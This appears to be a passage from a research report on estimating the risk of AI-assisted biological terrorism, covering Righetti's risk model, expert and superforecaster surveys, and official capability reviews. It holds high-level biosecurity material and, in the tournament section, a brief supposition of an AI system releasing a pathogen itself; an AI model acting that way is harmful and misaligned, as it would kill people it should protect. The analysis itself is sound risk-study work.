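| Baseline | 0.17% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
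| Biologists' success doubles to 40% | 0.69% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
| The share of STEM graduates and others who try doubles | 1.4% |

The simulation gives a median of 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000. These figures assume that developers add no safeguards, because Righetti wanted to show what safeguards might be worth. The summary on GovAI's website gives different figures for the model, including a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so people who quote the report may disagree about what it found.

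Only a third of the increase in the table comes directly from the trial, and the rest comes from assumptions about people the trial did not test and motives no trial could measure. The planning exercise does not change the numbers. Righetti reasons that people who need AI to complete the laboratory work would be less capable than those who can do it today, and that better plans would roughly make up for this.

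A trial that Active Site ran in 2025 gives some idea of how far models were from this threshold. Beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from nine points worse with AI to six points better, so an improvement of ten points looks unlikely for the models of that time. The comparison is imperfect because Active Site's participants had eight weeks and did separate, simplified tasks, while Righetti imagined people with three months and $100,000 doing the whole job from the beginning, and nobody has published a trial of that kind.

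In a second scenario, AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. They rise this much because Righetti increases the toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million and extends the top of the range to 100 million. In this model, help with discovery mainly raises the death toll of an epidemic, whereas help for beginners mainly makes one more likely.

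### Which numbers matter most

The most influential baseline figure is the share of biologists with PhDs who would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti's range for it, which reflects uncertainty about the motives of 150,000 people, runs from 0.03 to 3 in a million. With everything else fixed, moving from the low end to the high end raises the annual chance from about 0.06% to 1.3%. That increase is nearly as large as the effect of the whole AI scenario. The other main source of uncertainty is how deadly the worst epidemics would be.

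Greater willingness raises the risk more when capability also increases. If the share of people willing to try doubled among STEM graduates and others but AI made nobody more capable, the annual chance would rise from 0.17% to 0.23%. Once AI has enlarged the pool of capable people, the same doubling adds more than half a percentage point. Righetti found the same pattern in his simulations. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised the share willing to try to one in a million. When he made both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

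In the main scenario, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the number of people the epidemic kills are the same before and after AI. Uncertainty about them affects the estimated number of deaths but not the ratio between the two point estimates. If every epidemic were a tenth as deadly, AI would still multiply the risk by the same amount. The claim that such an AI system would make these attacks about seven times more likely is therefore more reliable than the claim that it would cause 12,000 deaths a year, though it still depends on the guesses about skill and motive.

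### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to read a draft and give their own estimates. The experts included Rocco Casagrande, who had taken the test tubes to the White House meeting, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote a book on biological weapons threats called *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* Righetti chose experts with differing views, and paid each expert $1,000 and each forecaster $400. The table shows their median estimates, with the median lower and upper estimates in brackets.

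| Estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Annual chance, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) |
| Deaths a year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

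The reviewers' medians are close to his, though somewhat lower for the AI scenario. But the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey is a better check because its participants had not seen his estimates. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several parameters, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

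Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become extremists, and two thought they were more likely. This matters because the baseline depends heavily on the high rate for biologists. If biologists were only as likely to try as other STEM graduates, the annual chance would fall from 0.17% to about 0.06%. One reviewer did not believe AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people did. A third complained that the process seemed to compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

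### Attackers can respond to the estimate

Terrorists, unlike machines, might read a risk assessment and change what they do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this makes standard probabilistic risk assessment unsuitable for terrorism. If attackers avoid whatever the defenders rank as most likely because they expect it to be guarded, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what would work and copy the defenders' top choice, the ranking comes true only because they followed it, and a random list would have been just as accurate.

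The problem remains even if the assessment is secret. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each to 200,000. An analyst using a conventional assessment would predict that the attacker will choose B, and so would recommend spending everything on B.

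But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 from attacks with B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 from attacks with A, for a total of 576,000. The defender's probabilities therefore led to the worse choice, even though they were correct given what the defender knew.

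In a later reply to critics, Brown and Cox warned that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts do not. They recommended working out the full set of attack probabilities that could be true and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad.

Righetti's model does not identify which target to defend, so the example applies to it only indirectly. The objection is most serious for the operational factor and the share who would try, which are fixed rates in the model. Better screening of DNA orders might send an attacker to a different supplier instead of stopping him. Publicity could also change how many people try. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that shootings and suicides can inspire imitators. He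 allows for some of this by doubling the share who try in the AI scenario, and suggests that later models should link motivation to the chance of success.

AI could also change what attackers know before they act. Brown and Cox point out that better information can reduce the threat, because an attacker who can research both plans in their example will sometimes give up after finding that neither would work. An amateur who learned from an AI system that his plan was hopeless might not attempt it, though he might also learn which part to fix.

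### There are almost no cases to check against

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of epidemic terrorism against past cases, because it has never happened. An engineer who predicts that a pump will fail once in ten years, by contrast, can watch a hundred pumps and find out within a year or two whether the estimate is reasonable. If the true annual chance of epidemic terrorism were 0.15%, the probability of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 93%. If the true chance were 1%, it would still be about 60%. Even 50 years without an epidemic would therefore do little to show whether the baseline or the AI scenario was closer to the truth.

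*Rare Events* (2009), a report for the US Department of Defense by the scientific advisory group JASON, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred. It added that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon", and that the urgency of a threat does not justify using a model without the normal scientific tests. The report was mainly about tools for predicting particular attacks rather than estimating an average rate, but both kinds of model lack cases to test them on.

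Terrorism in general is easier to study. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses the record of smaller attacks to forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The small attacks in that record are of the same general kind as the large ones. Past biological attacks have mostly used toxins and bacteria that do not spread between people, so they provide little information about epidemics.

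The public record is also incomplete. It contains about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions. If the same were true of epidemic weapons, an estimate based on public cases could be more than 30 times too low. Governments may have better information, but they would still need to know how many plotters they had missed.

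The AI side of the model has a similar problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), variable biological data, differences between places and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline for measuring AI's effect. The 1% figure for STEM graduates is therefore uncertain. Further trials could improve it, but no experiment can show how many people want to start an epidemic.

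Righetti accepts most of this. He calls the evidence on motives and on whether known viruses could cause an epidemic the weakest in the risk model, and thinks some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. But he argues that companies and governments will have to make decisions anyway. A board that releases an AI model without an explicit estimate has still made a judgement about the risk, and outsiders cannot see which assumption it got wrong. With an explicit risk model, a critic can replace one number and see how much the answer changes. GovAI's partners built an online version for this purpose.

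This is a good reason to use the model to organise a disagreement, but it doesn't answer JASON's objection to relying on the result. An estimate built from six stated guesses is easier to criticise than a single unstated guess, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Precise numbers can mislead

The US government has tried something similar on a much larger scale. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to regularly assess biological threats, according to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. The department completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, severely criticised it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The council found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and needlessly complicated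 probability models with far more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how the department had represented terrorists' behaviour.

Righetti kept his own model small partly because of this history. A reader can check six parameters by hand and find the inconsistent figures for the operational factor. A mistake of that size in a model with thousands of inputs might go unnoticed for years. But a small model can still be as wrong about terrorist behaviour as a large one, so simplicity does not solve the council's other problem.

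Multiplying many probabilities can also make an estimate too low, which Righetti calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose 1% of beginners would succeed in the laboratory and 20% of beginners would avoid the operational pitfalls. Multiplying these gives 0.2%. But those who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually determined and careful, so perhaps half of them would avoid the pitfalls, and the right answer would be 0.5%. Over several stages, such errors can make a plausible event look almost impossible. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and also asked them for an overall estimate, so that they could depart from the model's result.

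The result can still mislead when people repeat it. The full finding is that the annual chance might rise from between 0.02% and 1.4% to between 0.15% and 13%. The shorter version, "AI would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year", is much easier to remember but sounds like a count of actual deaths. Briefings that use the figure should include the range and say that the largest inputs are judgements.

### What the model leaves out

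Righetti limited the model to one threat so that he could examine it closely. The table lists the main exclusions.

| Excluded threat | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| Organised groups with more than five members | Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff, and would not have counted as a lone attacker. |
| State weapons programmes | States have experts and facilities, and AI might speed up their work. |
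| Anthrax and other agents that do not spread between people | A well-resourced group might still kill very large numbers with them. |
| Accidents | An outbreak can begin in a laboratory where nobody meant any harm. |
| Theft, or buying a pathogen from a supplier | An attacker who did this would not need to make the virus. |
| Attacks on crops | They could cause hunger and economic damage without infecting anybody. |
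| Entirely new kinds of organism | They might cause harm far outside the range of natural epidemics. |

He also focuses more on how AI spreads existing skills than on how it might extend what the best scientists can do. For these reasons, he suggests treating the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system that reached his thresholds. That is fair if his estimate for lone attackers is about right, but if it is much too high, the total could be lower than he thinks.

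The exclusions matter most when someone uses the model to decide that a risk is small. A developer could show that its system gave beginners no help, put that result into the formula and find hardly any increase in expected deaths. That calculation would be correct for lone amateurs but would not cover experts in a government laboratory. If any of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had been working for a state weapons programme, they would have been outside the model's scope.

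## How likely do experts and forecasters think it is?

Righetti split the risk into parts and estimated each one. The alternative is to ask knowledgeable people how likely the whole event is. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. The organisers define an event precisely enough that everyone is judging the same thing, recruit a panel and ask each member for a probability. They often let members see one another's answers and reasoning and then revise their own. They then combine the answers, usually by taking the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. Many panels also give conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an epidemic if AI reaches a particular level of ability.

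The structure prevents some common mistakes, such as everyone deferring to the most senior person in the room, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

### A 0.3% chance each year

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study, the largest of its kind. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included biologists from leading laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

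The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. If it stayed at that level, the chance over a decade would be about 3%.

The institute then described 13 abilities that AI might acquire and asked how each would change the forecast. The experts' median rose to 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade, if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' median rose less, to 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when they assumed two safeguards: AI companies would keep their most advanced models off public download sites and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and major economies would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers.

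The experts gave a slightly higher risk if a model did well in a written exam than if half of all non-experts could make influenza, which seems odd because the influenza scenario would be a far bigger change in the world. The difference is small, and the medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent. The experts may have treated the exam result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. Or they may have raised their estimates to somewhere above 1% whenever the institute told them that AI had become more capable. Their estimates rose by about the same amount for several of the other abilities, which fits the second explanation.

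Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is close to the experts' 0.3%, but the two estimates cover different events. His includes smaller epidemics and excludes any caused by states or accidents. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since Righetti thanks the institute for helping to run the survey of his 11 reviewers.

### Wrong in opposite directions

Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably gained another of the 13 abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

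The next set of forecasts was wrong in the other direction. Before Active Site's laboratory trial of beginners had produced results, the institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the results. The table gives the median forecast of how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

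| Group | With the internet only | With language models as well |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The estimates of the other 30 respondents, all biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking is only moderately reliable. Still, it is surprising that the virologists, who knew the work best, had the most faith in novices. Sceptics often argue that biologists understand how difficult laboratory work is and AI researchers don't, yet these virologists expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without help from AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how long it took them to learn, or had pictured more capable novices.

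The same kinds of people had therefore underestimated how soon models would get high test scores and overestimated how soon they would provide practical help. A plausible explanation is that they assumed a model good at troubleshooting questions would also be a good laboratory assistant. That assumption would have made the trial's result hard to predict, especially after o3 did so well in the exam. If so, the weakest part of these forecasts is the inference from a model's test scores to what a person can do with its help, and the 1.5% estimate depends on that inference.

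The condition attached to the 2025 study's 1.5% annual risk has been met, but the follow-up gives a good reason not to treat 1.5% as the current estimate. Its 77 respondents made their forecasts for 2028 after o3's result was public, and their median was again 0.3%, even though they were judging a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The second panel may have thought the exam mattered less than the first panel had expected.

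Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change given that AI gave beginners no measurable help in the trial, but a single trial of mid-2025 models should not change anyone's views about 2028 very much.

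The respondents also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a large effect. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. The estimated risk rises more slowly than the success rate. This makes sense because the definition also covers outbreaks from accidents and releases by experts, and a chatbot that trains beginners would have little effect on either.

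They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that if the trial were repeated, 7% of beginners using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That would be very slow progress, and the forecasts may be too low because the forecasters had just been surprised by a low result. Repeating the trial with current models would test this.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters disagreed about biological risk before chatbots entered the debate. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

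The first three rows of the table come from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 study of whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh its dangers. It uses the tournament's forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% (around 80 million) of the world's people. The last row comes from the summary that the institute wrote with Bridget Williams, and covers natural and engineered pathogens together.

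| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| A pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was more than 80 times the superforecasters'. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability of a natural pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 0.85% for the experts. Most of the disagreement was therefore about pathogens that people might make.

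The groups disagreed about the total risk, but they gave fairly similar answers when the organisers asked about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states. Williams suggests that one or both groups had failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates of the routes. The experts might also have been thinking of a route that the organisers had not listed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Either way, a policymaker's impression of how worried these experts were would have depended on whether the policymaker asked for one total or for several components.

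The written arguments help explain the disagreement. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. For a pathogen of any kind killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, several teams used the historical record to estimate a base rate of about 0.3% a year, then adjusted it for vaccines, travel and other changes. For biological weapons, most teams counted only attacks that had killed enough people to qualify, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or attackers who would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Forecasters who start from zero have little historical evidence to help them decide how much higher their estimate should be.

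Participants did not discuss extinction. The organisers worried about information hazards (harm from spreading true information), so they asked about extinction in separate surveys that did not request reasons. This was sensible, but it means nobody can examine the arguments behind the largest disagreement in the table.

The experts' figures also come from very few people. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. Williams says they are unlikely to be representative of the field, because the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. There were more superforecasters, but they had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

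### One in five by 2030?

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a much higher figure, a one-in-five chance within five years of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". The figure comes from the survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For weapons and cyberattacks, they gave the catastrophic level an average of 21% (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%). When they assumed that governments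 and companies took "pragmatic" precautions, the average was 12%.

An annual risk of about 4.6% would produce 21% over five years. That is some 15 times the median in the institute's studies of epidemics, but the experts were answering a different question:

- The category includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as biological ones. The experts gave no separate figure for biology.
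- A catastrophe did not have to kill anyone, since financial and political harm also counted.
- The 21% is an average, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the institute reports medians.

The scoring method may have raised the numbers too. People dividing 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, which is hard to believe of all of them. The researchers describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and warn that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting. They designed the survey to rank risks against each other, and it is better suited to that. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for severity, and more experts named them as a main concern than any other risk.

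The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 0.08% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if it progressed slowly, and a 1% chance if it progressed rapidly. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. These estimates cover every way AI might kill people. For smaller disasters, the forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the cause, and they ranked deliberate weapons use lower.

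### Older warnings and what came of them

Some expert forecasts of biological terrorism are old enough that the periods they covered have ended. In 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which collected answers from 85 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, including former cabinet members, generals and weapons inspectors (Lugar, 2005). Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" was 10% over five years and 20% over ten. The averages were much higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%.

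No such attack happened in those ten years. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to hold up. But a 10% forecast means that an attack probably won't happen. The panel also gave ten-year medians of 20% for a nuclear attack and 40% for a radiological "dirty bomb" that affected much of a city, and neither happened. If the three risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%. The medians may have been too high, but the absence of all three attacks is only weak evidence that they were.

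Individual answers varied widely. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question on biology, four put the chance at 97% or more and three put it below 4%. Both groups had access to the same public news, and many of them had held security clearances.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects examples of how people used Lugar's survey. One blog turned estimates of 30% to 40% into a "30 to 40 percent increase" in the likelihood of an attack. A master's thesis put the risk of an attack within five years at "as high as 50 percent", which was Lugar's rough figure for all four kinds of weapon combined. Lugar had said that he did not intend a scientific poll, but most people who quoted him left that out.

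The collection also includes a criticism from Carl Bialik of *The Wall Street Journal*, who argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating the danger because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them funding. Politicians who commission surveys often want alarming results too. This warning is fair and applies to some of the people who now advise on AI and biology, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong. AI companies, meanwhile, have an incentive to play down risks that might delay a product.

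In December 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction went further than Lugar's panel. It said terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast in a report to President Obama and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

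Whether the commission was wrong depends partly on what counts as an attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski said the prediction rested on a government estimate that counted even a single letter bomb killing one person or a few. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin to Obama and a senator, and nobody died. The prediction came true if those letters count, but not if an attack has to cause mass destruction. Even then, the commission could have claimed that governments had acted urgently enough to prevent one. The forecast sounded alarming, and Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, responded that it was "time to retire the fear card". But a forecast that can be defended after so many different outcomes gives readers very little information.

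### Why nobody can score the main forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If an attack did not happen, someone who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it a 97% chance scores 0.94. Averaging scores over hundreds of questions separates good forecasters from bad ones.

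The method stops working when the event is very rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. After a year without one, they score 0.000009 and 0.000225, both of which look almost perfect. The first forecaster will score slightly better in every year without an epidemic, but it would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by odds of 20 to 1, and by then the technology they were judging would be long obsolete. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) considers a similar problem with predictions of nuclear terrorism, which has also never happened.

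An outbreak would be stronger but still limited evidence, favouring the higher estimate by five to one. People would argue about whether it was man-made, as they still do about COVID-19. The organisers of the 2022 tournament planned for this by asking a panel to judge the origin of each outbreak. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance of a laboratory leak, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

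The best available substitute is to score forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner, and Parry and colleagues did this with the Active Site trial. They identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted its results, ten of them superforecasters. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of the group's estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range. Predicting how beginners will do in a laboratory is also only a small part of predicting an epidemic, and has little to do with predicting how many people want to cause one.

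### Who answers

The people who take part in these studies differ from those invited. According to the forum post *there is minimal quality data on expert concern*, the Forecasting Research Institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 study, and 46 (3%) finished it. The institute had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. A virologist who thinks the subject is far-fetched is unlikely to spend that much time on it, but a very worried one may be too busy to finish. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to know, though most critics assume that worried people are more willing to volunteer.

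The other panels have similar problems. In the 2022 tournament, the same post reports, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention and money to catastrophic risks. The MIT and Queensland researchers could track invitations for only some participants, and 20% of those they invited completed the survey. Other participants had volunteered. Lugar had a much higher response rate, with 85 replies to 132 invitations, but he chose people whose opinions he valued. He also left out serving officials, who would have had the most recent intelligence.

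The post's author prefers a small 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part. They were substantially worried about engineered pathogens and slightly more worried about natural ones. Thirteen people are too few to settle the question, but a response rate of about half gives a better sample than a rate of 3%. Sending a short questionnaire to a larger, random sample of virologists would cost little compared with a laboratory trial. Their answers would be less thoughtful than those of people who had spent 15 hours on the problem, and nobody knows whether careful thought matters more than a representative sample.

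### What the median leaves out

Respondents to the follow-up study disagreed widely about the risk, although both of the institute's studies report 0.3%. A quarter of the 77 respondents put it at 0.005% or less, or at most one epidemic in 20,000 years. Another quarter put it at 1% or more, or at least one a century. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of at least 200. A government that accepted the lower estimate could reasonably ignore man-made epidemics and spend the money on natural ones, but one that accepted the higher estimate would respond very differently.

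Some of the disagreement may come from different beliefs about past pandemics. Someone who believes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory counts at least one man-made pandemic in the last 50 years, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Someone who believes it came from animals can start from a much lower rate. The two could give very different forecasts even if they agreed about AI.

Researchers have argued since the mid-1990s about how likely terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is, and have divided into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. They all rely on the same short list of cases. An attack that is easy to picture, like the anthrax letters, tends to seem more probable than it is. Decades without a mass-casualty attack can make one seem less probable than it is, because people assume that what has not happened yet will not happen. Since these biases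 work in opposite directions, knowing that experts are biased is little help in deciding whether to adjust their estimates up or down.

After Parry and colleagues showed the respondents the trial's result and one another's forecasts, the range of answers became much narrower. Some respondents had presumably learned something from the trial, but others may have moved towards the group because an extreme answer is uncomfortable to defend. Either could have narrowed the range, so the narrowing does not prove that the estimate had become more accurate.

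The choice between median and mean matters here too, as it did for Righetti's expected deaths. Suppose five forecasters give annual risks of 0.005%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.3%, roughly four times as high, almost entirely because of one person. If organisers published every answer anonymously, readers could see when one person accounts for the difference. When researchers at the University of Washington asked Lugar's office for the anonymous responses to his survey, the office declined, citing privacy.

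## How do official assessments judge the risk without a probability?

Governments seldom publish a probability for a biological attack, and some keep their estimates secret. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security compared the main risks to the country but classified all its likelihood and impact figures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. There is also very little evidence to base an estimate on. After a workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that armies and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons, and that specialists have a clearer sense of the danger than of any existing threat (CGSR 2026).

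Governments and their advisers often use methods that don't depend on a precise probability. They review what AI tools can do, score the tools one by one, place scenarios on a grid, or rehearse the response to an imaginary pandemic.

### Reviewing what the tools can do

The main American review is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025. Its committee asked how much biological design tools add to what scientists could already do. It divided biological engineering into designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and found that AI helped most with ideas and designs. Somebody still has to make the organism and test it. The committee then considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

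| Task | The committee's judgement in March 2025 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Design a single molecule, such as a toxin | Tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local. | Anthropic found experts using its models in work on new toxic compounds. |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict a few relevant features, but the data were poor and the biology was very complex. | The virus researcher Jason Kaelber thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. |
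| Design a virus from scratch | No tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data that could train one. | AI wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. |

Researchers announced the bacterial viruses six months after the review. They contradict it only if "from scratch" includes close relatives of known viruses, which all the working designs were. The committee's main conclusion was that AI tools could not be used to design and build something able to cause an epidemic, and no published result has overturned that. But the simpler claim that AI can't design viruses is now out of date.

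The committee attributed much of the limitation to a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures, most of which individual laboratories had contributed over decades. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genetic sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. The National Academies also discuss the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Scientists have unusually good data on these viruses but still have to make and test many AI designs to find a few that work.

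Because data tend to come before new abilities, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. For example, if researchers assembled a large dataset linking viruses' genes to how the viruses spread, the government would check for new models that could use it. If a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce, officials would assess the risk of its use in weapons.

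This lets officials prepare without guessing when an ability will arrive, but it is hard to decide when a condition has been met. About 5% of the designs in the bacterial virus experiment worked. One official might call that predictable because the team could expect some successes from each batch, while another might call it unpredictable because any given design would probably fail. They could also disagree about whether a virus that is 92% identical to a natural one is new.

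The review has a narrower scope than its title suggests. The committee excluded general chatbots, so it did not examine how they might help beginners, which is the subject of much of the public debate. It also said it had not done a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider intentions as well as technology. The committee did discuss the possibility that AI agents would reduce the need for tacit knowledge. By July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was describing agents that can plan, remember earlier steps and use outside tools to do complex work.

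The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers general-purpose AI, including chatbots. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. The report reviews existing research and, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, makes no specific policy recommendations.

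Its biology section describes considerable progress since the previous edition. AI "co-scientists" can now support leading researchers, and some have independently reached findings that human scientists had not yet published. This is better evidence about what AI can do for experts than for beginners.

A broad review can show a minister where experts agree, but it can't replace experiments that nobody has done. It also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, too early to include the models released later in the year or the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September.

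### Scoring the tools one by one

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to help governments that want to act on these reviews decide which biological tools to look at first. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe, that design tools create different dangers from language models, so tests designed for chatbots may miss those dangers.

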